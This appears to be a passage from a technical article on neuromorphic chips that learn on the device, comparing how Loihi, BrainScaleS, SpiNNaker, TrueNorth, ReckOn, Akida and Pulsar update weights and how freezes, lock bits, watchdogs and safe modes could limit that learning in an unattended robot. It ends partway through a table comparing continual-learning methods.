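# Hardware limits on neuromorphic chips: freezing learning, watchdog circuits and safe modes

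## Neuromorphic chips, on-chip learning and controls built into the chip

A neuromorphic chip is a processor with a layout modeled on the brain. Its many small neuron circuits send each other brief events, called spikes, across weighted connections, called synapses. The chip stores the weights close to the neurons that use them, whereas a conventional computer moves data between a processor and a separate memory. The network that runs on the chip is called a spiking neural network (SNN). Because the circuits do little work until a spike arrives, the chip can run on very little power. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) lists 65 milliwatts for IBM's 2014 TrueNorth chip and 2.26 watts for Intel's Loihi 2, compared with 700 watts for an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor.

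Most neuromorphic chips run a network that engineers trained beforehand on ordinary computers, but some can also change their own weights while they work. Plasticity is change in a network's connections caused by the network's own activity. On-chip learning is plasticity that the chip computes and stores without a host computer. It is useful because the network can adapt to new conditions, whereas a network with fixed weights works well only while conditions resemble its training data. Frenkel and Indiveri (2022), in *ReckOn*, name new users, environments and tasks as changes that make a fixed network perform worse. Their fabricated chip, also called ReckOn, uses 46 microwatts while learning and 20 while running without learning.

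On-chip learning also makes a device harder to vouch for, because its behaviour may change after it has been tested. A device that works offline cannot send in its logs or receive corrections as a connected one can, so whatever limits its learning has to be built into it.

### The neuron and its learning rule

The usual model of a spiking neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It holds a single number, its membrane potential U, and updates that number at every time step t. Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*, write the update as

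U[t] = β·U[t−1] + W·X[t] − θ·S[t−1]

Here X is the input (1 if a spike arrives, 0 if not), W is the weight of the synapse that carries it, and β is the fraction of the old potential that remains after one step, while the rest leaks away. When U exceeds the threshold θ, the neuron fires (S = 1), and the next update subtracts θ.

With their example values of β = 0.9, W = 0.5 and θ = 1, suppose the neuron starts at zero and receives an input spike at every step. Its potential rises to 0.5, then to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.95, just below the threshold, and then to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.355. The neuron therefore fires on the third step, and its potential on the fourth is 0.9 × 1.355 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.7195. If only one input spike had arrived, the potential it added would have leaked away without making the neuron fire.

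A weight sets how strongly a spike affects the neuron that receives it. ReckOn stores each weight as an 8-bit number in ordinary on-chip memory. Some analog designs store it as the electrical conductance of a tiny memory device.

A learning rule is the formula that turns local spike activity into changes of a weight. The best-known one is spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). If the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving neuron, the synapse grows stronger, because the one spike may have helped to cause the other. In the opposite order it grows weaker. Sjöström and Gerstner (2010), in *Spike-timing dependent plasticity*, give the common form, where Δt is the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sending neuron's:

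ΔW = A₊·exp(−Δt/τ₊) for Δt > 0

ΔW = −A₋·exp(Δt/τ₋) for Δt < 0

Both time constants τ are around 10 milliseconds. Suppose the amplitude A₊ is 0.05, chosen only for illustration, and the sending neuron fires 5 milliseconds before the receiving one. The weight then increases by 0.05 × exp(−0.5), or about 0.030, from 0.500 to 0.530. When the same neuron runs again, its potential goes to 0.530 and then to 0.9 × 0.530 + 0.530 = 1.007, which is over the threshold. This one update therefore makes the neuron fire on the second step instead of the third.

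A chip can do this without storing any spike times. Each spike leaves a trace, a number that decays over some milliseconds, and the chip reads that number when the next spike arrives on the other side of the synapse. This method uses few resources, but it also leaves no record of why a weight changed unless a designer adds a log. Many rules also include a third factor, a signal such as reward or error that gates the update or sets its sign. ReckOn's rule, for example, includes an error-dependent signal.

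### A robot that nobody can reach

One example is a small, battery-powered wheeled robot that inspects the service ducts under a large building. Distance sensors feed spikes into a neuromorphic chip, and the chip's output neurons set the speed of two wheels. A bumper switch supplies the third factor for learning, so hitting a wall weakens the connections that were active just before. An ordinary microcontroller starts the chip, loads its weights and manages the battery. Learning is useful here because the wheels wear and the sensors gather dust.

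This robot is imaginary but plausible. Frenkel and Indiveri's comparison of earlier learning chips includes a manufactured chip for micro-robots that handled obstacle avoidance on 690 microwatts. *Adaptive Robotic Arm Control with a Spiking Recurrent Neural Network* (2024) puts the ReckOn design on a board with reprogrammable logic (an FPGA) to control a robot arm.

Such a machine might lack a radio link partly because transmitting takes so much energy. LoRaWAN is a long-range radio protocol common in battery-powered sensors. In *Energy-Aware LoRaWAN Design for Long-Lived Agricultural Sensing*, Dickinson, Nagaraja and Ahmed (2026) measured 0.035 to 0.355 joules per confirmed message on the better of two boards. ReckOn, at 46 microwatts, could keep learning for between 13 minutes and a little over two hours on the energy of one such message. In *Motion-Coupled Sensing*, Tahir, Baig and colleagues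 (2026) found a similar imbalance in a batteryless sensor for waste bins, where one transmission took about 57.5 millijoules and starting the microcontroller took 0.45 millijoules.

Energy use alone doesn't rule out a radio, though. Dickinson and colleagues also show that sending 24 short messages a day uses 0.233 milliwatt-hours on the better board, while the other board used 9.24 milliwatt-hours a day in sleep mode alone. The robot has enough energy to report hourly, and its motors will use far more than either the messages or the sleeping board. The limited energy supply is still a reason to avoid constant contact. Concrete may block the signal anyway, and in other settings distance also limits contact. *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics* (Kaczmarek, 2026) considers robots near the Moon, where communication delay prevents people from intervening in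 real time.

Over a LoRaWAN radio link, a robot first loses the ability to send detailed logs. *Limitations*, a guide from The Things Network, which operates a public LoRaWAN network, gives data rates in Europe of 250 bits to 11 kilobits per second, sent in small packets some minutes apart. *Uplink and Downlink messages and the Duty Cycle*, from the Dutch telecoms company KPN, adds that a device on the 868 MHz band may transmit only 1% of the time. ReckOn holds about 132,000 weights of 8 bits each, so sending one full copy within those limits would take about 2.7 hours to 4.9 days, before packet overhead. A robot can report that it is alive or send a short summary of its weights, but it can't keep anyone up to date on what it has learned.

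Remote shutdown and updates face a different problem, which is that low-power devices rarely listen for messages. The Things Network's *Device Classes* explains that Class A devices, which use the least power, open two short listening windows after each of their own transmissions and cannot receive messages the rest of the time. If the robot reports once a day, a stop command can take most of a day to reach it, and if a fault has disabled the transmitter, the command never arrives. Class C devices listen almost continuously but usually need mains power. A Class A device has to switch to another class to receive a firmware update over the air.

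### Five controls that travel with the device

Freezing a network means stopping plasticity in some or all of its synapses. The network still spikes and the robot still drives, but the frozen weights no longer change. A freeze preserves bad behavior the network has learned as well as good, so its timing matters a great deal.

A weight bound lets learning continue within set limits. The bound can apply to a single weight, the total weight a neuron receives, or the amount of change in a given time. With a ceiling of 0.52 on the synapse in the worked example, the neuron would have kept firing at the third step.

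Other controls monitor the running system instead of its weights. A watchdog timer is an independent counter that the software must restart at regular intervals. If the software hangs and the counter runs out, the timer resets or disables the system. A basic watchdog detects only missed restarts, so it does not catch a controller that restarts the timer on schedule while sending unsafe steering commands.

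For that case the robot needs a fallback controller, a simple program or circuit that engineers have verified in advance. It might stop the wheels whenever an obstacle is near and otherwise drive the robot slowly back to the entrance. A separate checked component, the decision module, chooses which controller drives the outputs. While the fallback controller is driving the robot, the robot may be in a safe mode, a predefined restricted state such as frozen weights, limited speed or stopped motors.

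Attestation uses a secret key in the device to give evidence of which code, learning rules and weights the device holds, but it doesn't prevent anything by itself. Whoever collects the robot from the duct can use this evidence to check whether any of these have changed since it went in and, if so, what it holds now.

### What makes a control hardware-enforced

Chips expose their settings through registers, small storage cells whose bits switch functions on and off. One bit might enable learning and another the watchdog. A control is hardware-enforced only if neither the learning system nor ordinary software can write to it. The first code to run at start-up may set the control, but after that the circuit itself has to block changes.

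A software flag fails this test, since any program that can reach the flag can change it. Some registers with "lock" in their name are little better. The *W7500x Reference Manual*, for an ordinary microcontroller, describes a lock that keeps rogue software from disabling the watchdog, but it also gives the fixed value that opens the lock. The lock will stop a program that writes to the wrong address by accident, but not one written to supply that value.

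Software can close a real lock bit but cannot reopen it. In one Texas Instruments microcontroller family, software cannot change critical control registers once their lock bits are set, and only a reset unlocks them (Texas Instruments, 2020). OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, has registers of the same type, in which software can write a 0 to close the lock but cannot write the 1 that would reopen it. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues hardware and software weaknesses, describes the usual sequence, in which trusted start-up code programs the settings after a reset and then locks them.

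Whether a lock holds depends on how it is implemented. MITRE's *Improper Prevention of Lock Bit Modification* describes lock bits that software can still change after they are set. MITRE's *CWE-1232* describes locked registers that become writable again after the chip sleeps and wakes, which is a particular concern for a device that sleeps most of the time to save battery. A lock also has to cover every route to the same function. Locking the bit that enables learning does little if software can still write new weights directly into memory. Because a reset opens the lock, the start-up code must close it again after every watchdog reset, before other software runs.

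A chip can program a one-time fuse bit once and never restore it. A fuse that permanently disables learning suits a device that must never learn again, but would be a poor choice for a robot whose owner wants to retrain it periodically. *Boot and security control (BSEC)*, a chapter in a manual from the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, explains that the chip copies certain fuses into registers at reset, and that software can overwrite those copies unless a further lock protects them. If the circuit that disables learning reads such a copy instead of the fuse itself, software could turn learning back on whenever the copy is unlocked.

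All of these examples come from conventional microcontrollers and a security chip. ReckOn, a neuromorphic design, is far from meeting the same standard. According to *Heterogeneous SoC Integrating an Open-Source Recurrent SNN Accelerator for Neuromorphic Edge Computing* (2026), an ordinary serial interface (SPI) gives access to both its internal memory, which holds the weights, and its configuration registers. That is convenient for research, but in the duct robot it would let any software on the microcontroller rewrite the network unless the designer put a barrier in between.

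### Four sources of trouble

Accidental faults can also corrupt memory. Kaczmarek lists radiation among the hazards for robots in space, and on the ground a dip in battery voltage can have the same effect. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by half its range, far more than any single STDP update of the size worked out above.

Harmful learning is different because every circuit works correctly. If dust on the left sensor registers as a wall, the robot keeps turning right, and the learning rule reinforces whatever was active. Sjöström and Gerstner note that simple rate-based learning is inherently unstable in this way, because inputs that make a neuron fire more grow stronger and then make it fire even more. Someone can also feed the robot bad data on purpose, by blocking its path in a pattern or tapping the bumper. In *Securing On-Chip Learning*, Nazari, Gubbi and colleagues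 (2024) count manipulation of the learning process among the main risks of on-chip learning in SNNs. Poisoned data and a real change in the surroundings can produce much the same signals inside the chip.

The third source is software that can access the control registers. Hardware enforcement addresses this source most directly. The software may be malicious, or it may be a maintenance routine with a bug that switches learning back on. This can happen with nobody near the robot, since the faulty code may have been on board since the last service.

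An attacker with physical access has the most options, and has time to use them if the robot is unattended. Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems*, separate passive attacks from active ones. A passive attacker measures a side channel, a physical signal such as power use that reveals internal data. An active attacker injects faults, for example by disturbing the supply voltage or firing a laser at the chip. Much of the evidence they review for neuromorphic and in-memory hardware comes from simulation, with few measurements on fabricated chips, so it is uncertain how serious the danger is. But even a lock bit that software cannot bypass may fail if a well-timed voltage disturbance makes the processor skip the start-up instruction that sets it.

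## Where learning takes place on existing neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips differ in what changes their weights. Some use a fixed circuit, others use a small programmable engine next to the weight memory or an ordinary processor running a program, and a few cannot learn at all. These differences largely determine where a designer could place a control on learning. If a fixed circuit computes the updates, the designer mainly has to protect its settings and the weight memory. But anyone who can replace a program that computes the updates can replace the learning rule and any limits written into that program.

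### Loihi and Loihi 2: a programmable learning engine

Intel released its Loihi research chip to outside groups in 2018 and introduced Loihi 2 in 2021. According to *Loihi Architecture overview* (Davies, 2019), the first Loihi has 128 neuromorphic cores, each with up to 1,024 neurons and 128 kilobytes of memory for synapses. Three conventional x86 processors on the same chip set up the network and translate data into spikes and back.

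Learning can change three values in each synapse. The weight takes 1 to 9 bits. The delay, the number of time steps a spike waits before it takes effect, takes up to 6 bits. The tag, a scratch variable for more complicated rules, takes up to 8 bits. A synapse with all three at full width needs 23 bits, so a core can hold at most about 45,600 of them. Intel's headline figure of 128 million synapses per chip works out to one bit per synapse.

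A learning engine in each core updates these values. Intel's *Custom Learning Rules*, a tutorial for a software model of the engine, explains that every rule has to be a sum of products. With Z standing for the weight W, the delay D or the tag T, the change is

dZ = Σᵢ gᵢ · Sᵢ · (Fᵢ₁ · Fᵢ₂ · …)

The constant S sets the size and sign of a product. The factors F can be traces, spikes, constants or the synapse's own three values. The condition g determines when the engine evaluates the product: when the sending neuron has spiked (written x₀), when the receiving neuron has spiked (y₀), or at regular intervals regardless of spikes (u). The engine has two traces for the sending neuron, x₁ and x₂, and three for the receiving neuron, y₁ to y₃. Davies gives 20 and 200 steps as example decay time constants. The faster traces reflect the order of individual spikes, and the slower ones reflect how often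 a neuron fires.

In this notation, the tutorial's version of STDP is

dW = −2·x₀·y₁ + 2·y₀·x₁

Each spike adds 16 to a trace, and the time constant is 10 steps. Suppose the weight starts at 50, as in the tutorial, and the sending neuron fires 5 steps before the receiving one. By the time the receiving neuron fires, x₁ has fallen to 16 × exp(−0.5), or 9.7. The second product therefore adds 19.4, and the weight rises to about 69. If the neurons fire in the opposite order, the first product subtracts the same amount and the weight drops to about 31. (The chip works in integers, so its results would differ slightly.)

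Swapping the two signs in the learning rule would make the network weaken the connections it was supposed to strengthen. In Lava, Intel's open-source programming framework, a rule is a short line of text, so someone could sabotage it this way by changing a couple of characters.

The engine records spikes and applies the resulting changes at the end of a learning epoch, rather than after each spike. An epoch lasts two time steps in the tutorial. Longer epochs save time and power. In *Real-time Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2025) lengthened the epoch from 1 step to 20 on a fabricated chip. Their network ran 20 times faster, and its dynamic power, the part that depends on activity, fell by a factor of 3.5. Because the weights don't change between updates, the end of an epoch would also be a convenient time to check them.

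A control that covers only the weights would miss some of what Loihi can learn, because its learning rules can also change synaptic delays. The leaky neuron from the previous section has a threshold of 1 and keeps 90% of its potential after each step. If two spikes arrive together through synapses of weight 0.6, the potential reaches 1.2 and the neuron fires. If a learning rule has lengthened one delay by five steps without changing either weight, the first spike's contribution has leaked away to 0.35 when the second arrives. The total is then only 0.95, and the neuron doesn't fire.

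Tags can cause a different kind of surprise. One of Davies's example rules handles rewards that arrive late:

T ← T − A₋·x₀·y₁ + A₊·x₁·y₀ − B·T

W ← W + C·r₁·T

In this rule, spike timing changes only the tag T, which decays slowly at a rate set by B. The weight W changes when a reward r₁ arrives. If a control blocked changes to W but left T running, the tag would keep tracking recent activity, and the first reward after the block ended could write that activity into the weight. A rule that uses the u condition can change weights even when no neuron is spiking, so disconnecting the duct robot's sensors would not necessarily stop it from learning.

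Davies's diagram of a core shows the learning rules stored in a small microcode memory. Each synapse has a profile number that selects one of these rules, so synapses in the same core can learn in different ways. Management commands reach the core over the same on-chip network as the spikes, so software on the x86 processors can probably load a new rule, switch a synapse to another profile or overwrite a weight directly. Locking any one of these routes would leave the other two open. The diagram also shows a single point where the core arbitrates commands. A filter there that blocked management writes after start-up might cover all three routes, although the learning engine would keep running.

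A lock on learning has to cover more on Loihi 2 than on the first Loihi. Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2* describes neurons that run short microcode programs and can compute a separate third factor for each receiving neuron. The first Loihi offered only a broadcast reward. Hajizada and colleagues add that a neuron program can write traces directly. A new neuron program could therefore change the inputs to the learning rule while leaving the rule itself as its designers approved it.

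Their experiment is a good example of how much can depend on parts outside the learning engine. The network learns to recognize 40 categories of objects from video, and each of its "prototype" neurons stores one learned pattern in its input weights. The neuron that best matches an image fires first and suppresses the rest. Only this winner then learns, by the rule

Δw = α·r·(x − w·y)

where x is the input, y the neuron's activation and α the neuron's own learning rate. The third factor r is +1 if the network named the object correctly and −1 if it did not, so it moves the stored pattern toward the image or away from it. After 25 rounds of training the network was right 90% of the time, and each update took 0.05 millijoules.

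However, the chip received r from a Python program on a conventional processor, which calculated it by comparing the network's answer with the correct label. Anyone who could alter that program could reverse the direction of learning without editing the rule or the weights. In the duct robot, someone could do the same by altering the bumper switch or the software that reads it.

Neither Davies nor Intel describes a lock on the learning engine. This is weak evidence that no lock exists, because both documents are overviews and Intel gives the lowest-level software for Loihi 2 only to members of its research community. A designer would still need to ask Intel before relying on a lock.

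### BrainScaleS-2: analog sensors and an embedded processor

BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, splits learning between analog and digital circuits. Its analog neurons run about a thousand times faster than biological ones. *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) lists 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses on the full chip. Each synapse stores a 6-bit weight in its own digital memory, so the weights do not drift, although the analog circuits that use them are less stable.

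Friedmann, Schemmel and colleagues built and measured an early prototype with 2,048 synapses (*Demonstrating Hybrid Learning in a Flexible Neuromorphic Hardware System*, 2016). A small analog sensor in each synapse measures the time between a spike from the sending neuron and one from the receiving neuron, and converts it into a value that shrinks exponentially as the gap grows. The sensor adds this value to one of two stores, A₊ if the sending neuron fired first and A₋ otherwise, without yet changing the synapse's weight.

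Later, a converter turns both stores into 8-bit numbers. An embedded processor reads them, takes the difference A = A₊ − A₋ and computes a new weight in software. In the prototype's test the program was

w′ = w + λ·(w_max − w)·A if A > 0

w′ = w + λ·α·w·A otherwise

after which the system cleared the sensors. Friedmann and colleagues' simulations used λ = 0.4, α = 1, w_max = 1 and a starting weight of 0.5. With those values and a reading of A = 0.5, chosen here for illustration, the new weight would be 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6. Six bits allow steps of 1/64, so the synapse would store 38/64, or about 0.594.

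The sensors only measure, so no learning rule can change a weight while the embedded processor is stopped, however the neurons fire. The processor is therefore an obvious place for a control, but a bus from outside the chip can also write to the synapse memory. A gate on the memory's write port would control writes from both the processor and the bus.

The full-size chip has two embedded processors with 16 kilobytes of memory each. In the process described by Spilger, Müller and Schemmel (2024) in *Integrating programmable plasticity in experiment descriptions for analog neuromorphic hardware*, the user writes a learning rule in C++, a host computer compiles it and loads it onto these processors before the run, and a separate FPGA board starts the program in step with the experiment. While the network runs, the program can freely change the chip's wiring and parameters.

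The processor can change the wiring because each synapse stores a 6-bit label next to its weight, as *Structural plasticity on an accelerated analog neuromorphic hardware system* (2019) describes. The label selects which sending neuron the synapse responds to, so a new label makes a new connection. *An Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Hardware System Emulating NMDA- and Calcium-Based Non-Linear Dendrites* (2017) sketches a use in which the processor keeps synapses whose two neurons tend to fire together and gives new labels to others. In the duct robot, rewiring could connect the left sensor to neurons that used to receive input from the right one. A weight bound would not prevent this, since every weight could stay within its range.

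Spilger and colleagues' framework lets a programmer assign a learning rule to selected groups of neurons and synapses, but the hardware does not confine learning to those groups. The assignment exists only in software, and the compiled program runs without an operating system on processors that can reach the rest of the configuration. A hardware control would need its own list of permitted addresses, which neither processor could edit.

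Running a protective rule on the same processor also has a drawback. If another rule runs for too long, the scheduler skips most of the turns the protective rule missed and runs only the latest one, late. A rule meant to calm overactive neurons could therefore act too rarely. The chip's speed makes this worse, because a supervisor that checked the weights once a second would leave the network unwatched for about 17 minutes of network time between checks.

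The older BrainScaleS-1 had no such program. Its long-term learning relied solely on STDP, and *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) calls this inflexibility the system's main shortcoming. That is probably right for research, but a fixed circuit might be an advantage in a device that has to work unattended, because there is less to verify and an attacker cannot load a different rule into it.

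### SpiNNaker and SpiNNaker2: learning as ordinary software

The SpiNNaker chip, from a project led by the University of Manchester, has no learning circuit. In *SpiNNaker*, Navaridas, Furber and colleagues (2013) describe a chip with 18 small ARM processor cores and 128 megabytes of external memory in the same package. Each core is meant to simulate about 1,000 neurons in software, and the learning rule is part of that software.

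Where the weights are stored affects how the learning rule works. As *Supervised learning of spatial features with STDP and homeostasis* (2023) explains, SpiNNaker keeps the weights in external memory, and a core copies the relevant ones into its local memory only when a spike arrives from the sending neuron. The core therefore waits for the sending neuron's next spike to calculate the weight changes that earlier spikes should have caused, instead of updating a weight when the receiving neuron fires.

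So the weights in memory can be slightly out of date. If a sending neuron has stopped firing, some weight changes for its synapses are still pending. Whoever freezes the network then has to decide whether to apply or discard them, and a copy of the memory alone would not be enough to determine how the network would have continued.

A host computer uploads the system software and the neural application. When a chip starts up, the first working core to claim a register becomes the Monitor Processor. The Monitor Processor can use a hardware block called the System Controller to disable or reset other components. Navaridas and colleagues designed these mechanisms and a set of watchdogs to keep very large machines running when parts fail, and tested them on four-chip systems. A designer could use the same hardware to shut down the cores that run a learning program.

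The weak point is the software that the Monitor Processor runs. Before accepting it, the chip performs a cyclic redundancy check, which compares a short checksum with the data. This catches transmission errors but does not stop an attacker, who can easily compute the right checksum for a malicious program. A neighboring chip can also reach the System Controller through a debugging route and even replace the start-up code. This is useful for repairing a big machine, but in an unattended robot with more than one chip, a designer would have to close that route too.

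SpiNNaker2 follows the same approach with 152 newer ARM cores. *The SpiNNaker 2 Processing Element Architecture for Hybrid Digital Neuromorphic Computing* (Höppner, Yan and colleagues, 2021) describes cores that each have 128 kilobytes of local memory and circuits that speed up common calculations. The chip has two networks, one for data and one for configuration. The configuration network can reach every register during start-up, and it keeps working when large transfers block the data network. If a trusted core had sole use of the configuration network after start-up, a stop command could get through however busy the chip was, but the paper doesn't describe such a restriction.

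Béna, Wunderlich and colleagues (2024), in *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2*, show how far software learning can go. Backpropagation, the standard way to train conventional neural networks, sends errors backward through the layers to work out how each weight should change. Béna and colleagues split a version of it for spiking networks into four programs:

- The first sends input spikes into the network.
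- The second simulates a layer of neurons, forward during the task and then backward in time with the error signals.
- The third compares the timing of the output spikes with the correct answer.
- The fourth runs on a single core, which collects the results from the other cores, computes the new weights and writes them back.

The demonstration used a small network of 5 inputs, 120 hidden neurons and 3 outputs, trained to sort points into three classes. The network had only 960 weights because it was limited to the cores' local memory. Processing and learning from one sample took 61 milliseconds, and the chip drew 0.45 watts, nearly 10,000 times the power that ReckOn uses while learning. The tasks were very different, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but the higher power draw would drain a small battery much faster.

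In this setup one core writes all the new weights, so blocking its writes would freeze the network. But the software determines this arrangement, and other programs could let many cores write weights. *Efficient Reward-Based Structural Plasticity on a SpiNNaker 2 Prototype* (2019) describes software that also rewires connections, running on a four-core test chip. A general control would have to sit in front of the memory and stop every core from writing to the protected region. It would also have to cover direct memory access, which Béna and colleagues use, because it moves data without using a core's normal instructions and memory protection inside a core usually doesn't apply to it.

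### TrueNorth and NorthPole: no learning on the chip

IBM's TrueNorth has no on-chip learning. Engineers train its networks on conventional computers and then transfer the finished parameters to the chip. The original paper, *A million spiking-neuron integrated circuit with a scalable communication network and interface* (2014), describes a chip with a million programmable neurons and 256 million configurable synapses, where "configurable" means that someone can set the synapses from outside.

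NorthPole, a later IBM research prototype, is also designed to run networks, not train them. It doesn't use spikes, but it keeps memory next to computation, an idea taken from neuromorphic design. IBM's abstract for *Neural inference at the frontier of energy, space, and time* describes a chip that has no external memory and appears to the rest of the system as an active memory chip. A community hardware guide, *NorthPole*, lists its three main commands as write input, run network and read output.

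This is a promising interface for a locked device. If the designer loaded the weights at start-up and then allowed only those three commands, ordinary software would have no obvious way to change the network. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *IBM's Energy-Efficient NorthPole AI Unit*, each core has 768 kilobytes of shared memory for weights, programs and neural activations. The activations have to change every time the network runs, so the lock would need to write-protect some addresses and leave others writable.

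A device can still learn even if its neural chip cannot. If the duct robot used TrueNorth, its microcontroller could record sensor data, compute new weights overnight and load them in the morning. This would be slow, but it would still change the robot's behavior. With these chips, the control should be on how weights are loaded, and the microcontroller needs as much scrutiny as the neural hardware.

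### ReckOn, Akida and Pulsar: chips for small devices

The duct robot would more likely use a chip built for very low power. One such chip, ReckOn, does learn after deployment, using a dedicated circuit that updates its weights with a version of a rule called e-prop. Béna and colleagues summarize e-prop as combining traces kept at each synapse with a global error signal, without sending errors back through the layers. ReckOn's configuration registers can adjust its rule but cannot replace it with an entirely different one.

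That leaves the registers and the weight memory to protect, both of which can be reached through the serial interface described earlier. ReckOn's open-source design also helps here. An outside engineer could add a lock to the circuit description and test it on an FPGA before paying for a chip, whereas only the maker of a closed commercial chip can do that.

Akida, a commercial design from the Australian company BrainChip, can also learn in the field, but only in the last layer of a network. The earlier layers keep the weights the developer loaded. The last layer uses one-bit weights and is meant to add new categories, such as another spoken keyword, from a few examples. BrainChip supplies the learning method, and the developer chooses settings such as how quickly a neuron's plasticity declines. This restriction helps a safety engineer because on-chip learning cannot alter the features that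 the earlier layers extract. However, a faulty last layer can still mislabel those features, and software that can load a whole new model can bypass the restriction.

In 2025 the Dutch company Innatera launched Pulsar, a microcontroller for sensors that combines spiking hardware with a conventional RISC-V processor. Developers normally train their networks in advance with Innatera's software. It is less clear whether Pulsar can learn after deployment. Even if the spiking hardware has no learning circuit, the RISC-V processor might be able to compute and load new weights. A buyer who needs fixed behavior should ask Innatera which memories the firmware can write to while the device is running.

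As far as their published descriptions show, none of these chips has a lock that prevents its own software from turning learning back on. For now, a designer who wants one would have to build it around the chip or ask the maker for it. In the table, "fixed-function" means a circuit implements one rule with adjustable settings, and "microcoded" means a dedicated engine runs rules that a programmer supplies.

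| Chip | Where the weights are | What computes updates | On-chip learning | Who can change the rule | Documented lock on learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi | Memory in each core | Learning engine in each core | Microcoded | Software that configures the cores | None known |
| Loihi 2 | Memory in each core | Learning engine, with input from neuron programs | Microcoded | Software that configures the cores or loads neuron programs | None known |
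| BrainScaleS-1 | Digital memory on the chip | STDP circuits | Fixed-function | Nobody; settings only | None known |
| BrainScaleS-2 | 6-bit memory in each synapse | Embedded processors that read analog sensors | Software | Host that loads the processors' program | None known |
| SpiNNaker | External memory | ARM cores | Software | Host that uploads the application | None known |
| SpiNNaker2 | Core memory in Béna and colleagues' test | ARM cores | Software | Host that loads the cores' programs | None known |
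| TrueNorth | Memory on the chip | Nothing on the chip | Absent | Not applicable; outside software can load new weights | Not applicable |
| NorthPole | Memory in each core | Nothing on the chip | Absent | Not applicable; outside software can load new weights | Not applicable |
| ReckOn | Memory on the chip | e-prop circuit | Fixed-function | Nobody; settings only, through the serial interface | None known |
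| Akida | Memory on the chip | Learning circuit for the last layer | Fixed-function | BrainChip; developers choose settings | None known |
| Pulsar | Memory on the chip | Unclear | Unclear; developers normally train in advance | Unclear | None known |

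## Deciding what the device must go on learning

Before adding a lock on learning, a designer has to decide what it should lock. The simplest choice is to freeze every weight before the device leaves the workshop. This works if the device can do its job with those weights, and many can. *Spiking Neural Network Control of a Flapping-Wing Robot on Resource-Constrained Hardware* (2026), for example, describes a pretrained network that runs on an ordinary microcontroller and controls a small robot in flight. The tests did not cover wind gusts or outdoor flight, which the paper leaves to later work with online adaptation.

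New surroundings, new users, new tasks and worn parts are all reasons for a device to keep learning. It is harder to tell how much on-chip learning helps in each case, and whether something simpler would help as much.

### Learning when conditions change

In *Event-driven Vision and Control for UAVs on a Neuromorphic Chip*, Vitale, Renner and colleagues (2021) tested this on a two-rotor drone mounted on a stand so that it could only roll. They attached a 125-gram weight to one side and told the drone to hold various angles. They compared a conventional control program with fixed settings to a controller on Loihi with an extra pathway that learned a correction whenever errors built up past a threshold.

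With the weight attached, the fixed controller's error averaged 20.7 degrees over the six target angles, ranging from 19.6 to 22.3, and the learning controller's averaged 10.1, ranging from 6.9 to 16.0. Without the weight, the fixed controller was more accurate, with an average error of 8.9 degrees compared with 11.0 for the learning controller.

So learning added about 2 degrees of error when nothing had changed and removed more than 10 when something had. On those figures, learning would reduce the average error if the drone carried an unexpected load more than about a sixth of the time. The estimate is rough, because the controllers differed in more than learning. Vitale and colleagues attribute the Loihi controller's extra error to its coarse output, which had only about 360 possible values.

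*Nengo and low-power AI hardware for robust, embedded neurorobotics* (DeWolf, Jaworski and Eliasmith, 2020) reports a cleaner comparison, because the same fixed controller ran with and without a learned correction. A real robot arm reached for a target 50 times while holding an unexpected two-pound weight. Learning on Loihi reduced the extra error caused by the weight to 26.7% of what it was with the fixed controller alone.

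However, they also tried a PID controller, a standard industrial design that adds up past errors and corrects for the total. It has no synapses to change, and it reduced the extra error to 39.1%, so about five sixths of the improvement did not require neural learning. The learned correction can vary with the arm's position, whereas the PID controller applies the same accumulated correction everywhere. A duct robot with a worn left wheel pulls to the same side wherever it is, so a PID controller might be enough.

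A controller that doesn't learn may not cope as a machine ages. *Low-Power Low-Latency Keyword Spotting and Adaptive Control with a SpiNNaker 2 Prototype* (2020) describes a test in which extra weight on a robot arm imitated aging. The PID controller failed to adapt, while a learning controller improved from one movement to the next. A designer would have to try both kinds of controller on the actual machine.

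Simply leaving plasticity on does not help either. In *Synaptic motor adaptation*, Schmidgall and Hays (2023) simulated a four-legged robot and scored how well it walked. On rough ground, a spiking network with fixed weights scored 4.6 and one with ordinary plasticity scored 4.5. The score rose to 5.9 only when the researchers also trained a third factor to steer the plasticity.

### Learning new categories: the CLP-SNN experiment

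A frozen network has no output for a category it never learned, so new categories are a stronger reason to keep learning than worn parts are. The most detailed measurements come from Hajizada and colleagues' object-recognition experiment on Loihi 2, introduced in the previous section. Their network, CLP-SNN, is a spiking version of the Continually Learning Prototypes (CLP) algorithm. Its 40 categories came from OpenLORIS, a collection of videos for testing robot vision.

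An ordinary neural network, already trained on a large set of photographs, turned each video frame into 1,280 numbers describing its features. This feature extractor stayed fixed, and only the last layer learned. That layer had 300 prototype neurons with 7-bit weights. If a frame resembled none of the stored patterns closely enough, the chip copied its features into an unused neuron, which then stood for that frame's category.

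Each training round used one short clip per category, without shuffling the clips or repeating earlier ones. Accuracy rose from 55.4% after one round to 90.0% after 25, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. Each update took 0.33 milliseconds.

The researchers ran several other methods on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots. Nearest class mean keeps one average pattern per category. Streaming linear discriminant analysis (SLDA) also tracks how the features vary together. Replay stores old examples and trains on them again. The table gives each method's results on the faster of the Jetson's two processors.

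| Method | Hardware | Accuracy after 1 round | Accuracy after 25 rounds | Time per update (ms) | Energy per update (mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP-SNN | Loihi 2 | 55.4% | 90.0% | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| CLP | Jetson CPU | 57.0% | 93.0% | 1.19 | 9.38 |
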